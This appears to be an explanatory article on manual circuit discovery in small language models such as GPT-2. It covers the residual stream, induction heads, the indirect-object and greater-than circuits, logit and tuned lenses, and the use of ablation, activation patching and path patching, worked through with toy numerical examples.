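# Manual circuit discovery in language models: indirect objects, greater-than and arithmetic

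## What a circuit is and why the first studies chose simple tasks

Manual circuit discovery is a method for finding how a language model produces one particular kind of answer. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained neural networks. A researcher picks a narrow behaviour, such as completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and runs experiments to find which of the model's internal parts produce it and what each part does. The set of these parts is called a circuit. Most of this work dates from 2022 to 2024 and used models that were small even for the time.

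Three behaviours recur in this work: picking the right name in a sentence like the one above, picking a year later than a given one, and doing short sums. The first two studies used GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019.

### From prompt to prediction

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The Mary and John sentence has 14 tokens, including the comma. Researchers use short names for the positions that matter: IO is "Mary" (the indirect object), S1 and S2 are the first and second "John" (the subject), and END is the final "to", where the model produces its answer.

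The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of 768 numbers that encodes the token and its position. The 14 vectors then go through 12 layers. In each layer, the model's components compute something from the vectors and add the result back to them. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the running vector at each position the residual stream. They describe it as a communication channel that does no processing itself and is the only way the components can affect one another.

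Each layer of GPT-2 small has 12 attention heads and one MLP. Attention heads are the components that move information between positions. (The usual notation is layer.head, counting from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9.) A head has four learned matrices. It multiplies the residual vector at each position by the first three to get a query, a key and a value. To compute its output at a position, the head takes the dot product of the query there with the key at that position and at every earlier one. A function called the softmax turns these products into weights that add up to 1, and the weights are the head's attention pattern. The head then averages the values using those weights, multiplies the average by the fourth matrix, the output matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream. For position *i*:

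$$h_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} W_V x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is the residual vector at position *j*, $A_{ij}$ is the weight that position *i* gives to position *j*, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ are the value and output matrices.

Suppose a head at END puts a weight of 0.6 on "Mary" and spreads the rest thinly over the other tokens. Its output at END is then mostly the value from "Mary". If the value and output matrices together preserve a token's identity, the vector at END now encodes that name. The query and key matrices determine where a head takes information from, and the value and output matrices determine what it passes on. Elhage and colleagues point out that the two are separable, so a researcher can study each alone.

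An MLP, unlike an attention head, reads only the vector at its own position. It expands that vector into a wider layer of neurons, applies a nonlinear function to each neuron, and projects the result back down to the original size (in GPT-2 small, from 768 numbers to 3,072 neurons and back). An MLP at the end of a sentence can therefore use a number from the middle only after a head has moved that number to the end. This constraint explains much of the structure of the circuits for years and sums.

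After the last layer, the model rescales the vector at END and multiplies it by an output matrix, usually called the unembedding. This gives a raw score, or logit, for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary. Another softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

### Why one can ask what each part contributes

Since every component only adds to the residual stream, the final vector at END is a plain sum:

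$$x_{\text{final}} = x_{\text{embedding}} + \sum_{144\ \text{heads}} h + \sum_{12\ \text{MLPs}} m$$

Multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each term and adding the results. So the logit of "Mary" is the sum of 157 pieces, one per term, and so is the logit difference (the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John"). A researcher can rank the pieces of the logit difference to see which heads raise the logit of the right name relative to the other. Applying the output matrix to a component's output in this way is the idea behind the logit lens.

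The sum is also exhaustive, and this is a large part of its appeal. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, reason that if they check all 144 heads and all 12 MLPs, they cannot miss anything that affects the logits directly. (They leave out the embedding, since the last token of their prompt holds no information about the year in question.)

The rescaling before the output matrix is nonlinear, so the pieces are exact only up to a scale factor that depends on the whole vector. A more serious complication is that the sum shows only direct contributions. An early head may add nothing useful to the logits and still be essential, because a later head depends on what it wrote. The early head can change the later head's queries or keys, which alters where that head attends, or its values, which alters what it moves. Most of the work in a circuit study goes into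 tracing these indirect routes.

### Induction heads

The best-known case of two heads working together is also one of the simplest. If token A is followed by token B in a text and A appears again, B is a good guess for the next token. Researchers write this pattern as [A][B] … [A] → [B]. For example, after "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", the rule gives "sat".

One head cannot do this alone, because nothing about the token "sat" by itself marks it as the word that followed "cat". The mechanism that Elhage and colleagues worked out needs two heads in different layers:

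1. A previous-token head in an earlier layer attends from each token to the one just before it. At "sat" it adds the information that the preceding token was "cat".
2. The induction head, in a later layer, forms its query at the second "cat". That query matches keys that contain "preceded by cat", so the head attends to "sat".
3. The induction head copies "sat", which raises the logit of "sat" as the next token.

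An induction head's keys depend on the output of a head in an earlier layer, so induction heads appear only in models with at least two layers.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by its behavior on a random sequence of tokens followed by a copy of itself. The head attends to the token that came after the previous occurrence of the current token, and it raises that token's logit. The test is strict because knowledge of English can't help predict random tokens. The same behavior is useful for names the model seldom sees. GPT-2 small splits "Tchaikovsky" into four tokens, and once the name has occurred in a text, induction is enough to predict the rest of it from its first token.

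Induction heads appear in the circuit for picking the right name, but they have a different role there. Their output marks that a name has already occurred and where it occurred.

### What counts as a circuit

A previous-token head and the induction head that depends on it form a small circuit. Most later work follows the general definition in *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), the study of the Mary and John sentence. The paper treats the model as a graph whose nodes are terms in its computation, such as heads, neurons and embeddings, and whose edges are the interactions between them. A circuit is a subgraph responsible for some behaviour.

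Defining a circuit as the part of a model "responsible" for a behaviour leaves room for argument. Hanna and colleagues define it more strictly as a minimal subgraph that suffices to compute the task. The usual test for either definition is to disable everything outside the circuit and see whether the behaviour survives. The result depends heavily on how those parts are disabled and what score counts as survival.

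Studies also differ in which nodes they use. Wang and colleagues used heads at particular token positions and did not include MLPs as nodes. Hanna and colleagues included whole MLPs and then looked at single neurons within one of them. A circuit in this sense is specific to a set of prompts as well as to a model, since the evidence for it comes from those prompts.

The term "circuit" came from earlier research on image models. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, traced how neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 build on one another. Curve detectors combine into circle detectors, and detectors for eyes, snout, fur and tongue combine into a dog-head detector. The nodes in these circuits were features, meaning directions in a layer's neurons that correspond to something recognisable. A feature is a finer unit than a whole attention head. Chris Olah and others then applied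 the approach to transformers in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (December 2021), which covered toy models with at most two layers and no MLPs. They acknowledged having much less success with MLPs, which hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (March 2022) covered 34 transformers of various sizes, but its evidence for the large ones was mostly correlational. According to the course notes of Yao and Prakash (2024), *Circuit Discovery*, most mechanistic work before 2022 concerned particular features or neurons. The name-picking study, from later in 2022, was among the first to try to explain the whole computation from prompt to answer in a language model that was not built as a toy.

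### What made a task suitable

Wang and colleagues worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation in Berkeley. Before their paper came out, Redwood published a post, *Help out Redwood Research’s interpretability team by finding heuristics*, asking the public for more behaviours to study. Redwood wanted behaviours that occur in the model's training text and that a simple rule describes, ideally one that fits in a short Python function. It also wanted GPT-2 small to follow the rule. For the Mary and John sentence, the rule is to fill in the name that has appeared only once so far. Other candidates were acronyms ("Big Government Agency (" followed by "BGA") and verb agreement ("The keys to the cabinet" followed by "are").

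Hanna and colleagues later gave practical advice on setting up a circuit study. The model should produce the answer in one forward pass, which in practice means a single token, and there should be clear right and wrong answers. Each prompt needs a counterfactual partner of the same length that differs in one or two tokens and has a different answer, such as "Rome is the capital of" for "Paris is the capital of". Researchers need these pairs for patching, in which they run the model on one prompt but replace a component's output with its output from the other. The score should also change smoothly. Plain accuracy is a poor choice because a component can push the model well towards the wrong answer without changing its final answer.

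The indirect-object task, the Mary and John problem, meets nearly all of these criteria. Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates, with 100 English first names and short lists of places and objects, all one token long so that positions line up across sentences. The right answer is the indirect object and the natural wrong answer is the subject. They measured the logit difference between the two names, so anything that makes names in general more likely raises both logits and cancels out. Over 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1. The right name got 49% of the probability on average, so about half went to other continuations. For the counterfactual, they used the same templates with three unrelated names, which leaves no single sensible answer.

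An example prompt for the greater-than task is "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". Only two-digit tokens from 33 upwards are valid continuations. Because there is no single right token, Hanna and colleagues took the total probability of the valid years minus the total probability of the invalid ones. GPT-2 small scored 81.7% on this measure, which can range from −100% to 100%. The template can replace "war" with any of 120 nouns that can have a duration, and the counterfactual prompt changes the last two digits of the start year to 01.

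Tokenization was the main difficulty. GPT-2 splits 1732 into "17" and "32", but common years such as 1700 are single tokens, so the token "17" followed by "00" would never appear in ordinary text. Hanna and colleagues had to drop all such years and use only the twelfth through eighteenth centuries.

Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, used questions such as "How much is 25 plus 7?", with six templates for each of the four basic operations. They kept operands and results between 1 and 300 because their models' tokenizers split larger numbers. For the wrong answer to compare with, they used the result of a second question with different operands. GPT-2 small is too weak for this task, so they used models of 2.8 to 7 billion parameters, and even these were given two worked examples at the start of every prompt. The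 requirement that the model succeed at the task was harder to meet with three operands. GPT-J, their main model, answered fewer than 10% of these questions correctly, so they had to train a smaller model further on such questions before there was much to analyse.

### The streetlight

The indirect-object team called this way of choosing problems "streetlight interpretability", meaning that they studied behaviours they could already see clearly and left the rest. They acknowledged that they chose tasks they thought they would succeed at, and that this favours behaviours that are easy to interpret. They thought the indirect-object task was not representative of the behaviours people would most like to understand, and that studying it probably reveals little about how hard interpretability is in general. They suspected that most of what language models do consists of many small correlations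 spread over many components.

The three studies can show that tidy circuits exist and that the tools find them, which was an open question in 2022. But because researchers picked these behaviours for their tidiness, the studies cannot show what share of a model's behaviour is tidy. The choice of prompts within a task probably matters too. The logit difference on the indirect-object prompts had a standard deviation of about 40%, which the team could not explain, and they thought it likely that the model uses subtly different circuits for different templates.

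Small models were also easier to study, but they could do fewer tasks. GPT-2 small has 117 million parameters, and Redwood's call for tasks described it as "frankly not that good at most things". Larger models can do more, but are harder to study in fine detail. Stolfo and colleagues considered it impractical to test neurons one at a time in models with billions of parameters, so they measured whole attention blocks and MLPs instead.

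The gap has since grown. Kimi (2026) reports 2.8 trillion parameters for its open model K3, about 24,000 times as many as GPT-2 small, and the model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 93 layers and 104 billion parameters active for each token. K3's layers also draw selectively on the outputs of earlier layers instead of adding them all with equal weight, so anyone splitting its logits into contributions would first have to rework the simple running sum.

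## Reading a component directly with the logit lens and attention patterns

In GPT-2, where the simple running sum holds, a researcher can learn a lot about a component without changing anything in the model. The vector at a position has the same length at every depth, so the output matrix fits it anywhere, not only at the end. The pseudonymous nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, tried this on the middle layers and called it the logit lens:

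$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_\ell)\big)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual vector at some position after layer $\ell$, LN is the final layer norm (the rescaling step before the output matrix) and $W_U$ is the output matrix. The tokens with the highest probabilities are the ones the model would predict if the remaining layers added nothing. At the last layer, the formula gives the model's actual output. The method needs no training.

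### What the lens showed in GPT-2

nostalgebraist ran the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, on the abstract of the GPT-3 paper and printed the top token at each layer and position. The earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense. After that came shallow guesses, such as words that were at least the right part of speech, and somewhere in the middle a fairly good guess that later layers refined. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", an earlier layer ranked "oreceptor" first, and the correct "oregressive" overtook it later. The final answer was not always right either. After "175" the top token went from "million" to a comma, while the actual text had "billion".

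The post's author had expected the vector to change gradually across the layers, from resembling the input to resembling the output. Instead, after a single layer it already looked more like the final prediction than like the input token. This was puzzling in a text that repeats the phrase "when people say plasma", because the model correctly predicted the second "plasma" but the word ranked near the top only in the last few layers. The model must have kept "plasma" in some form that the lens did not show. After readers suggested also measuring the distance from the input, an addendum softened the claim, reporting that input tokens often kept a rank in the hundreds or thousands out of about 50,000 and that the first "plasma" was preserved very well.

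The logit lens is not guaranteed to work. A network could rotate its vectors at every layer and still compute the same function, and applying the output matrix to the middle layers would then give meaningless results. nostalgebraist argues that the lens works because each layer only adds to the vector, so the coordinates stay the same unless training pushes them to change. GPT-style training also penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones.

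### A worked example

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of three words and residual vectors of three numbers. The rows of its output matrix are (2, 0, 0) for "Mary", (0, 2, 0) for "John" and (1, 1, 0) for "the". This example omits the layer norm to keep the arithmetic short. The vector at END is (1, 2, 0) before an attention head acts, and the head adds (2, −1, 0).

| Vector | "Mary" | "John" | "the" |
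|---|---|---|---|
| Before the head: (1, 2, 0) | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| The head's output: (2, −1, 0) | 4 | −2 | 1 |
| After the head: (3, 1, 0) | 6 | 2 | 4 |

The scores are dot products, so "Mary" gets 2 × 1 + 0 × 2 + 0 × 0 = 2 in the top row. The softmax turns that row into probabilities of about 9%, 67% and 24%, so the lens's top prediction is "John". After the head acts, the probability of "Mary" is about 87%.

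### One head, one MLP, one neuron

The first and last rows of the table show the logit lens as nostalgebraist used it. Circuit researchers mostly project one component's output, as in the middle row. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this direct logit attribution. In the example, the head raises the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" by 6.

This number is better justified than a lens reading of a whole intermediate vector, which treats the later layers as if they did nothing. The head's contribution stays in the sum whatever those layers do, although they may add something that cancels it. The layer norm's scale factor is still a complication. Wang and colleagues left it out when they projected heads onto the two names, after finding that approximating it was complicated and gave similar plots and correlations.

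Hanna and colleagues used the projection at all three levels in their study of years. Given a start year of 1732, the relevant attention heads raised the token "32" above every other token in the vocabulary. This is wrong as a prediction, because the end year must be later, but they interpreted it as the heads bringing the start year to END for the MLPs there to use. A projection can therefore show a direct contribution to the answer or an intermediate result for another component, and one cannot tell which from the projection alone. Projecting the outputs of MLPs 9 and 10 gave higher scores to the years after the start year, as the task requires.

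For a neuron, the projection splits into a fixed part and a part that varies with the prompt. An MLP's output is a sum over its neurons,

$$m = \sum_k a_k w_k ,$$

where $a_k$ is the activation of neuron *k* on this prompt and $w_k$ is its vector of output weights, which never changes. Multiplying $w_k$ by the output matrix gives a list of the tokens that the neuron raises and lowers. In the toy vocabulary, a neuron with output weights (1, −1, 0) has the scores 2, −2 and 0. With an activation of 3, it adds 6, −6 and 0.

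The prompt can change the overall strength of a neuron's direct effects on the logits, but not their relative sizes across tokens. Hanna and colleagues concluded that no single neuron could compute greater-than, because the valid years differ from prompt to prompt. The computation requires summing the effects of many neurons.

### Where the lens misreads

The lens worked less well on other models. nostalgebraist found in 2021 that it failed on GPT-Neo, a family of open models, and tried a variant that also runs the model's last layer before decoding. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that the variant helped only partly. On a passage from the paper that introduced the transformer, the original logit lens gave no interpretable predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. On BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top token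 was often just the input token in more than half of the layers.

They also found that the logit lens is systematically biased. Averaged over many texts, the probabilities it gives for an intermediate layer should match the model's average output. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two differed by 4 to 5 bits in most layers, measured by KL divergence (how far apart two distributions are). For comparison, the KL divergence between the outputs of Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters was 0.0068 bits. This undermines the idea that each layer updates a belief, because an earlier distribution isn't a sensible belief if it is predictable that later layers will move probability towards certain tokens.

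Belrose and colleagues point to two causes. Later layers may add roughly the same vector on every input, so assuming that they add zero shifts the reading by a constant. Different layers may also store the same information in different coordinates. Suppose that in the toy model an early layer stores "Mary" in the second number and a later layer moves it to the first. The early vector (0, 2, 0) then stands for "Mary", but the lens gives "John" a score of 4 and "Mary" a score of 0.

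Their remedy, the tuned lens, learns a correction for each layer:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

The vector $b_\ell$ supplies the missing constant, and the matrix $A_\ell$ changes the coordinates. In the toy case, $A_\ell$ would swap the first two numbers and recover "Mary". Training adjusts both to make the output match the model's own final distribution rather than the true next token. It therefore does not reward the lens for learning facts about language that the model lacks.

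For a model with vectors of 768 numbers, each $A_\ell$ has about 590,000 entries. Training a full set of corrections took under an hour on one machine with eight A40 GPUs, and a set trained on a base model also worked well on a fine-tuned version of it. The tuned lens was less biased than the logit lens and predicted better on every model family tested. Another test erased directions from the residual stream one at a time, at one layer of a Pythia model, to check whether the tuned lens relied on the same information as the model. The directions that mattered most to the tuned lens also mattered most to the model's output (rank correlation 0.89).

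### Which lens to trust

A lens that predicts a model's output well may still be poor at showing how the model reaches it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) compares lenses on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, a far larger model than those in the circuit studies. In one prompt, the model has to work out "Mars" to reach the answer "red". With layers numbered from 0 to 100, the tuned lens ranked "red" first from layer 38 onwards, while "Mars" appeared only at lower ranks, if at all. The logit lens gave meaningless fragments below layer 58, then showed "Mars" followed by "red".

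The likely reason is that training teaches the tuned lens which final outputs usually accompany a given vector, so its predictions include conclusions that the model has yet to compute. In the first third of the network, its matrix had almost no effect, and its whole advantage over the logit lens came from the constant $b_\ell$, which is the same for every text.

Gurnee and colleagues propose a third method, the Jacobian lens. It also multiplies the vector by a matrix $J_\ell$ before decoding, but they compute the matrix from derivatives instead of fitting it to predictions. The derivatives measure how a tiny change in the vector at layer $\ell$ would change the final vectors at that position and later ones, averaged over a thousand prompts. The logit lens is the special case in which $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix.

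They tested the logit lens, the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens on six sets of prompts, each with a known intermediate concept that was neither in the prompt nor the predicted next token. The Jacobian lens recovered these concepts best on every set. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two sets and substantial on four, and the tuned lens came last. The tuned lens was best at predicting the model's next token at every depth, and the Jacobian lens was worst. Circuit researchers look for intermediate steps, so the first test is the relevant one, and on that test the logit lens, a simple method from 2020, beat the tuned lens, its trained successor.

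In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, an outside researcher replicated the original paper's core claims on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. The reviewer still expects the Jacobian lens to miss concepts and produce many false positives, partly because every lens of this kind reports single tokens and many concepts have no token of their own.

GPT-2 seems to be an easy case for the plain logit lens, which Belrose and colleagues considered reasonably good there. In *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, a self-described beginner reports that the logit lens beat the Jacobian lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small. That is weak evidence, partly because the main measure was next-token prediction, where the Jacobian lens also did worst in Anthropic's tests. Token rankings can also mislead, because the model adds a fixed bias to each token's score, and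 this bias correlates with how common the token is (0.66 in the same post). Commas and other frequent tokens can therefore rank high whatever the vector contains. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that frequent tokens dominate early-layer predictions even with the tuned lens.

The lens is therefore more reliable late in a network, and earlier readings call for caution. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between writing systems, limited its readings to the last ten layers for this reason. Readings of the name and year circuits in GPT-2 small are fairly safe, because the lens suits that model and the components that researchers projected onto the vocabulary are mostly in its last third.

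### Attention patterns

The projection shows what a head writes, and the head's attention pattern shows where that information comes from. Researchers usually look at the pattern first because it is easy to obtain and plot. In the greater-than study, the relevant heads at END attended to the last two digits of the start year, which suggested that they were fetching those digits, and the projection then supported this guess.

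The logit lens and attention patterns can each mislead when used alone. GPT-2 small has heads that attend to a name and copy it to the output, and two other heads that attend to names in the same way but lower the logit of the name they attend to. Attention patterns alone would not distinguish the two kinds. Wang and colleagues therefore plotted how much each copying head attended to a name against how much it wrote in the direction of that name's logit. Over 500 samples, the correlation was above 0.81.

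A head that attends to "John" reads the residual vector at that position, which includes everything that earlier components have added to the word's embedding. In the indirect-object circuit, four heads at END give about half their attention to S2, the second "John". Part of the information they pass on is the position of the first "John". They don't attend to that token directly, but earlier heads have written its position into the vector at S2.

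Attention weights also don't measure how much information a head moves. They have to add up to 1, so a head attends somewhere even when no position contains useful information, and a large weight on a small value vector moves little of it.

### Why neither reading shows that a component matters

MLP 8 in the greater-than circuit looks unimportant through the logit lens because its projection has only a peak around the start year and no greater-than pattern. Yet when Hanna and colleagues replaced its output with the output from a prompt whose start year ended in 01, the model's score fell by 39% if the replacement reached only the later MLPs, and by 14% if it reached only the logits. Most of MLP 8's contribution passes through other components, while the lens shows only its direct effect on the logits. As an extreme example, a head in the toy model that writes (0, 0, 5) adds zero to every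 word's score, but a later head could read the third number and change its own output completely.

A logit-lens reading that shows nothing recognizable is therefore poor evidence that a component carries no relevant information. Kongmanee (2025), in *An Attempt to Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers*, notes that a low logit-lens score for a whole layer does not mean that the answer is absent from it. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) describes vectors that push a model towards performing a task when added to its activations, although the logit lens does not decode them.

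A clear reading can be just as misleading. A token that ranks first at layer 10 may lose its place by the last layer, as *PatchLens* (2026) notes, and the model may never use the information that put it there. Even a component that pushes directly towards the right answer can be dispensable. The heads that copy the right name in GPT-2 small have among the clearest readings in the literature, since they attend to the name and write it. But when Wang and colleagues disabled all of them at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads compensated.

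## Testing a component by ablation and patching

To test whether a model depends on a component, researchers change the component's output during a run and measure how much the model's answer changes. Ablation, the bluntest method, removes the component's information. Activation patching replaces the component's output with its output on a chosen prompt. Path patching does the same but lets the new value reach only some of the later components.

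### Ablation

Suppose a head writes 11 into the residual stream when the right answer is "Mary" and 9 when it is "John", so later components received only values near 10 in training. Zero ablation sets the head's output to 0. This removes the information about the name, but it also gives later components a value far from those they received in training. If the answer gets worse, we can't tell which change caused it. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results. They point out that 0 is an arbitrary value and that later components may rely on a head's average output as if it were a constant.

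Mean ablation replaces the head's output with its average over a set of reference prompts, an average value of 10 here. Later components then receive a typical value that no longer distinguishes the two names. Resample ablation instead uses the head's output on one other prompt, say a value of 9. The head does produce this value, but on a "Mary" prompt it is misleading as well as uninformative.

| Replacement | Value in the example | What it removes | What it leaves |
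|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Everything the component writes | Nothing |
| Mean | 10 | Whatever varies among the reference prompts | Whatever the reference prompts share |
| Resampled | 9 | Whatever differs between the two prompts | Whatever the two prompts share, plus information specific to the other prompt |

Zero ablation is the most destructive of the three. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024), which cuts a model down to the parts used for one task, had to keep more components under zero ablation than under mean ablation to maintain performance. Resampling avoids unfamiliar values but requires a matched partner for every prompt (*Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, 2026). *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) uses gradient descent to search for the constant that raises the model's loss least. By construction,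 no other way of removing all of a component's information gives a smaller loss, so less of the measured damage comes from a poor choice of value.

The replacement value also affects which components belong in the circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, show this with a tiny transformer whose algorithm is known because a compiler wrote its weights. At each position, the model outputs the fraction of characters so far that are "x". It uses one of its connections only to get the position of each character. Positions don't depend on the text, so resampling this connection changes nothing and the circuit can leave it out. Zeroing the connection removes the positions, so under zero ablation the circuit must include it. Three automated search methods that relied on resampling had seemed to make mistakes on this model, but all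 three were perfect when Miller and colleagues graded them against the circuit that is correct under resampling.

The same applies to the Mary and John sentence. Zero ablation finds a circuit that includes the components that determine that a name should come next, while mean ablation finds one that leaves them out because that decision is already given. Miller and colleagues conclude that "the task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology."

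### An average that kept too much

Wang and colleagues ran into this problem in early versions of their study, when they replaced each head's output with its average over indirect-object prompts. Their proposed circuit included heads that detect repeated names, but ablating these heads had little effect.

The cause was the choice of reference prompts, which were all indirect-object prompts and so all repeated a name. Suppose a head writes 1 whenever some name occurs twice and 0 otherwise. Its average over these prompts is 1, which is also what it writes on each of them, so replacing its output with the average changes nothing. Averaging removed the identity of the repeated name but kept the fact of repetition, which was enough for the rest of the model to use.

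To fix this, Wang and colleagues averaged over what they call ABC prompts, which contain three different names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to". These prompts keep the grammar of the original templates, but no name occurs twice. The toy head's average over them is 0, so ablating it now removes the signal. The team also took a separate average for each template, because the same position can hold a verb in one template and a noun in another, and mixing them would have destroyed grammatical information unrelated to the task.

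### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces a component's output with its output on a prompt that the researcher chose for a particular difference. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give this recipe:

1. Choose two similar prompts with different answers, such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in".
2. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its internal activations.
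3. Run it on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite one component's output with the saved one.
4. Compare the logits of "Rome" and "Paris" with those from an ordinary run on the Colosseum prompt.

Repeating steps 3 and 4 for every head or MLP shows where the difference between the two prompts matters. Patching is a form of resample ablation, and some papers use the two names interchangeably. It remains a standard tool. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave it, along with the logit lens and attention patterns, to an AI agent that analyses circuits.

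The idea comes from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics. A drug may act on a disease directly and also cause headaches, and the aspirin patients take for them may affect the disease too. The aspirin is a mediator, and the analysis separates the drug's effect through the aspirin from the rest of its effect. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied this to language models, treating the prompt as the drug and single neurons or attention heads as mediators. Models suit this analysis better than patients do, because the same model can be run on both versions of a prompt, while the same person can't be observed both with and without the drug.

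Their case study was gender bias. For the prompt "The nurse said that", GPT-2 small gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio $y$ of about 0.14. When they changed "nurse" to "man", the ratio rose to about 13.1. They defined three effects, each as a proportional change in $y$:

$$\text{total} = \frac{y(\text{man})}{y(\text{nurse})} - 1 \qquad \text{direct} = \frac{y(\text{man},\, z_{\text{nurse}})}{y(\text{nurse})} - 1 \qquad \text{indirect} = \frac{y(\text{nurse},\, z_{\text{man}})}{y(\text{nurse})} - 1$$

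Here $z$ is the mediator's output, and its subscript indicates which prompt it comes from. The total effect in the example is about 93. Activation patching measures the indirect effect, because it keeps the prompt the same and takes only the mediator's value from the other run. In a related test on pronouns, Vig and colleagues found that swapping the attention weights of 10 of the 144 heads had as much effect as swapping them all.

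### Breaking an answer and restoring it

Patching can go in either direction. Noising puts activations from the counterfactual prompt into a run on the original prompt and shows which components are necessary for the answer. Denoising puts original activations into a run on the counterfactual prompt and shows which components are enough to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other.

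Their example is a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together. The counterfactual prompt consists of random words. Noising either the head or the neuron breaks the answer. Denoising the head alone doesn't restore it, because the neuron still lacks "Peace". Denoising the neuron restores the answer completely, although nothing before it has changed, because its saved output already reflects what the head did on the original prompt. Restoring the answer by denoising a late component is therefore little evidence about whether earlier components matter.

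Noising, conversely, can miss redundant components. If either of two heads can supply the answer, noising one leaves the other working, so neither looks necessary, while denoising finds both. Backup heads in GPT-2 small, which take over when others fail, are an example.

### Why a patch reaches everything downstream

A patched component writes to the residual stream, and every later component computes from the altered vector. Changing the output of a head in layer 0 of GPT-2 small can change the outputs of all 132 heads in later layers and all 12 MLPs. Activation patching measures the combined effect of these changes.

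A toy model with three components shows the difference between this total effect and the direct effect. Head A writes 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the counterfactual. Head B, one layer later, doubles what A wrote. The last component, an MLP called M, adds the outputs of A and B and writes the amount by which their sum exceeds 1, or 0 if it does not. The logit difference is the sum of all three outputs.

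| Run | A | B | M | Logit difference | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | |
| Activation patching of A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −5 |
| Path patching from A to the output | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| Path patching from A to B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −4 |

A adds only 1 to the logit difference directly, which is all that projecting its output onto the logits would show. Patching A removes the whole 5, however, because B and M both depend on it. The second row alone doesn't show whether A raises the logit difference directly or through B. The last two rows distinguish these routes.

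### Path patching, step by step

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to measure the effect of one head, the sender, on one chosen receiver. The receiver can be the query, key or value input of a later head, or the final residual vector, from which the model computes the logits. Their algorithm uses four runs:

1. **Run the model on the counterfactual prompt and on the original prompt, and save all activations.** This takes two runs. In the toy model, A writes 0 and 1, and B writes 0 and 2.
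2. **Start a third run on the original prompt with the heads fixed.** The sender gets its output from the counterfactual prompt. Every other head stays frozen at its output from the original prompt, whatever its inputs now are.
3. **In the same run, let the MLPs and layer norms recompute, and save the input that the receiver would get.** The receiver does not act on this input yet, because its own output is still frozen.
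4. **Run the model on the original prompt a fourth time, changing only the receiver's input to the saved one.** Everything after the receiver recomputes normally. The change in logit difference measures the path.

If the receiver is the final vector, A's output becomes 0, B stays frozen at 2, and M is recomputed as 2 − 1 = 1. The logit difference is 3, so the direct effect is −2. If the receiver is B, the input B would receive in the third run is 0, and this value is saved. In the fourth run, A writes its normal 1, B writes 0 because of the saved input, and M also writes 0. The logit difference falls to 1.

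Freezing the other heads prevents the change in A from reaching B through a third head between them. Otherwise, we could mistakenly attribute the effects of both the direct and indirect routes to A's direct connection to B.

Wang and colleagues treated MLPs as part of the connection between heads, so the MLPs recompute, and "direct" here only rules out routes through another attention head. In the toy model, half of A's direct effect of −2 passes through M. Hanna and colleagues counted MLPs as nodes in their greater-than study, so they could patch the route from MLP 10 to the logits without changing what MLP 11 received from MLP 10.

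Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the model's output. They first took the final vector as the receiver and tried every head as the sender, and found the heads that copy the correct name. They then used the queries of those heads as receivers. For each path, they averaged the change in logit difference over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

### Effects that do not add up

In the toy model, the two path effects are −2 and −4, which add up to −6, but the total effect of A is only −5. The discrepancy comes from M, which drops by 1 when it loses only A's output and by 2 when it loses only B's, but can't drop by more than 2 in total. A component's importance thus depends on the state of the others.

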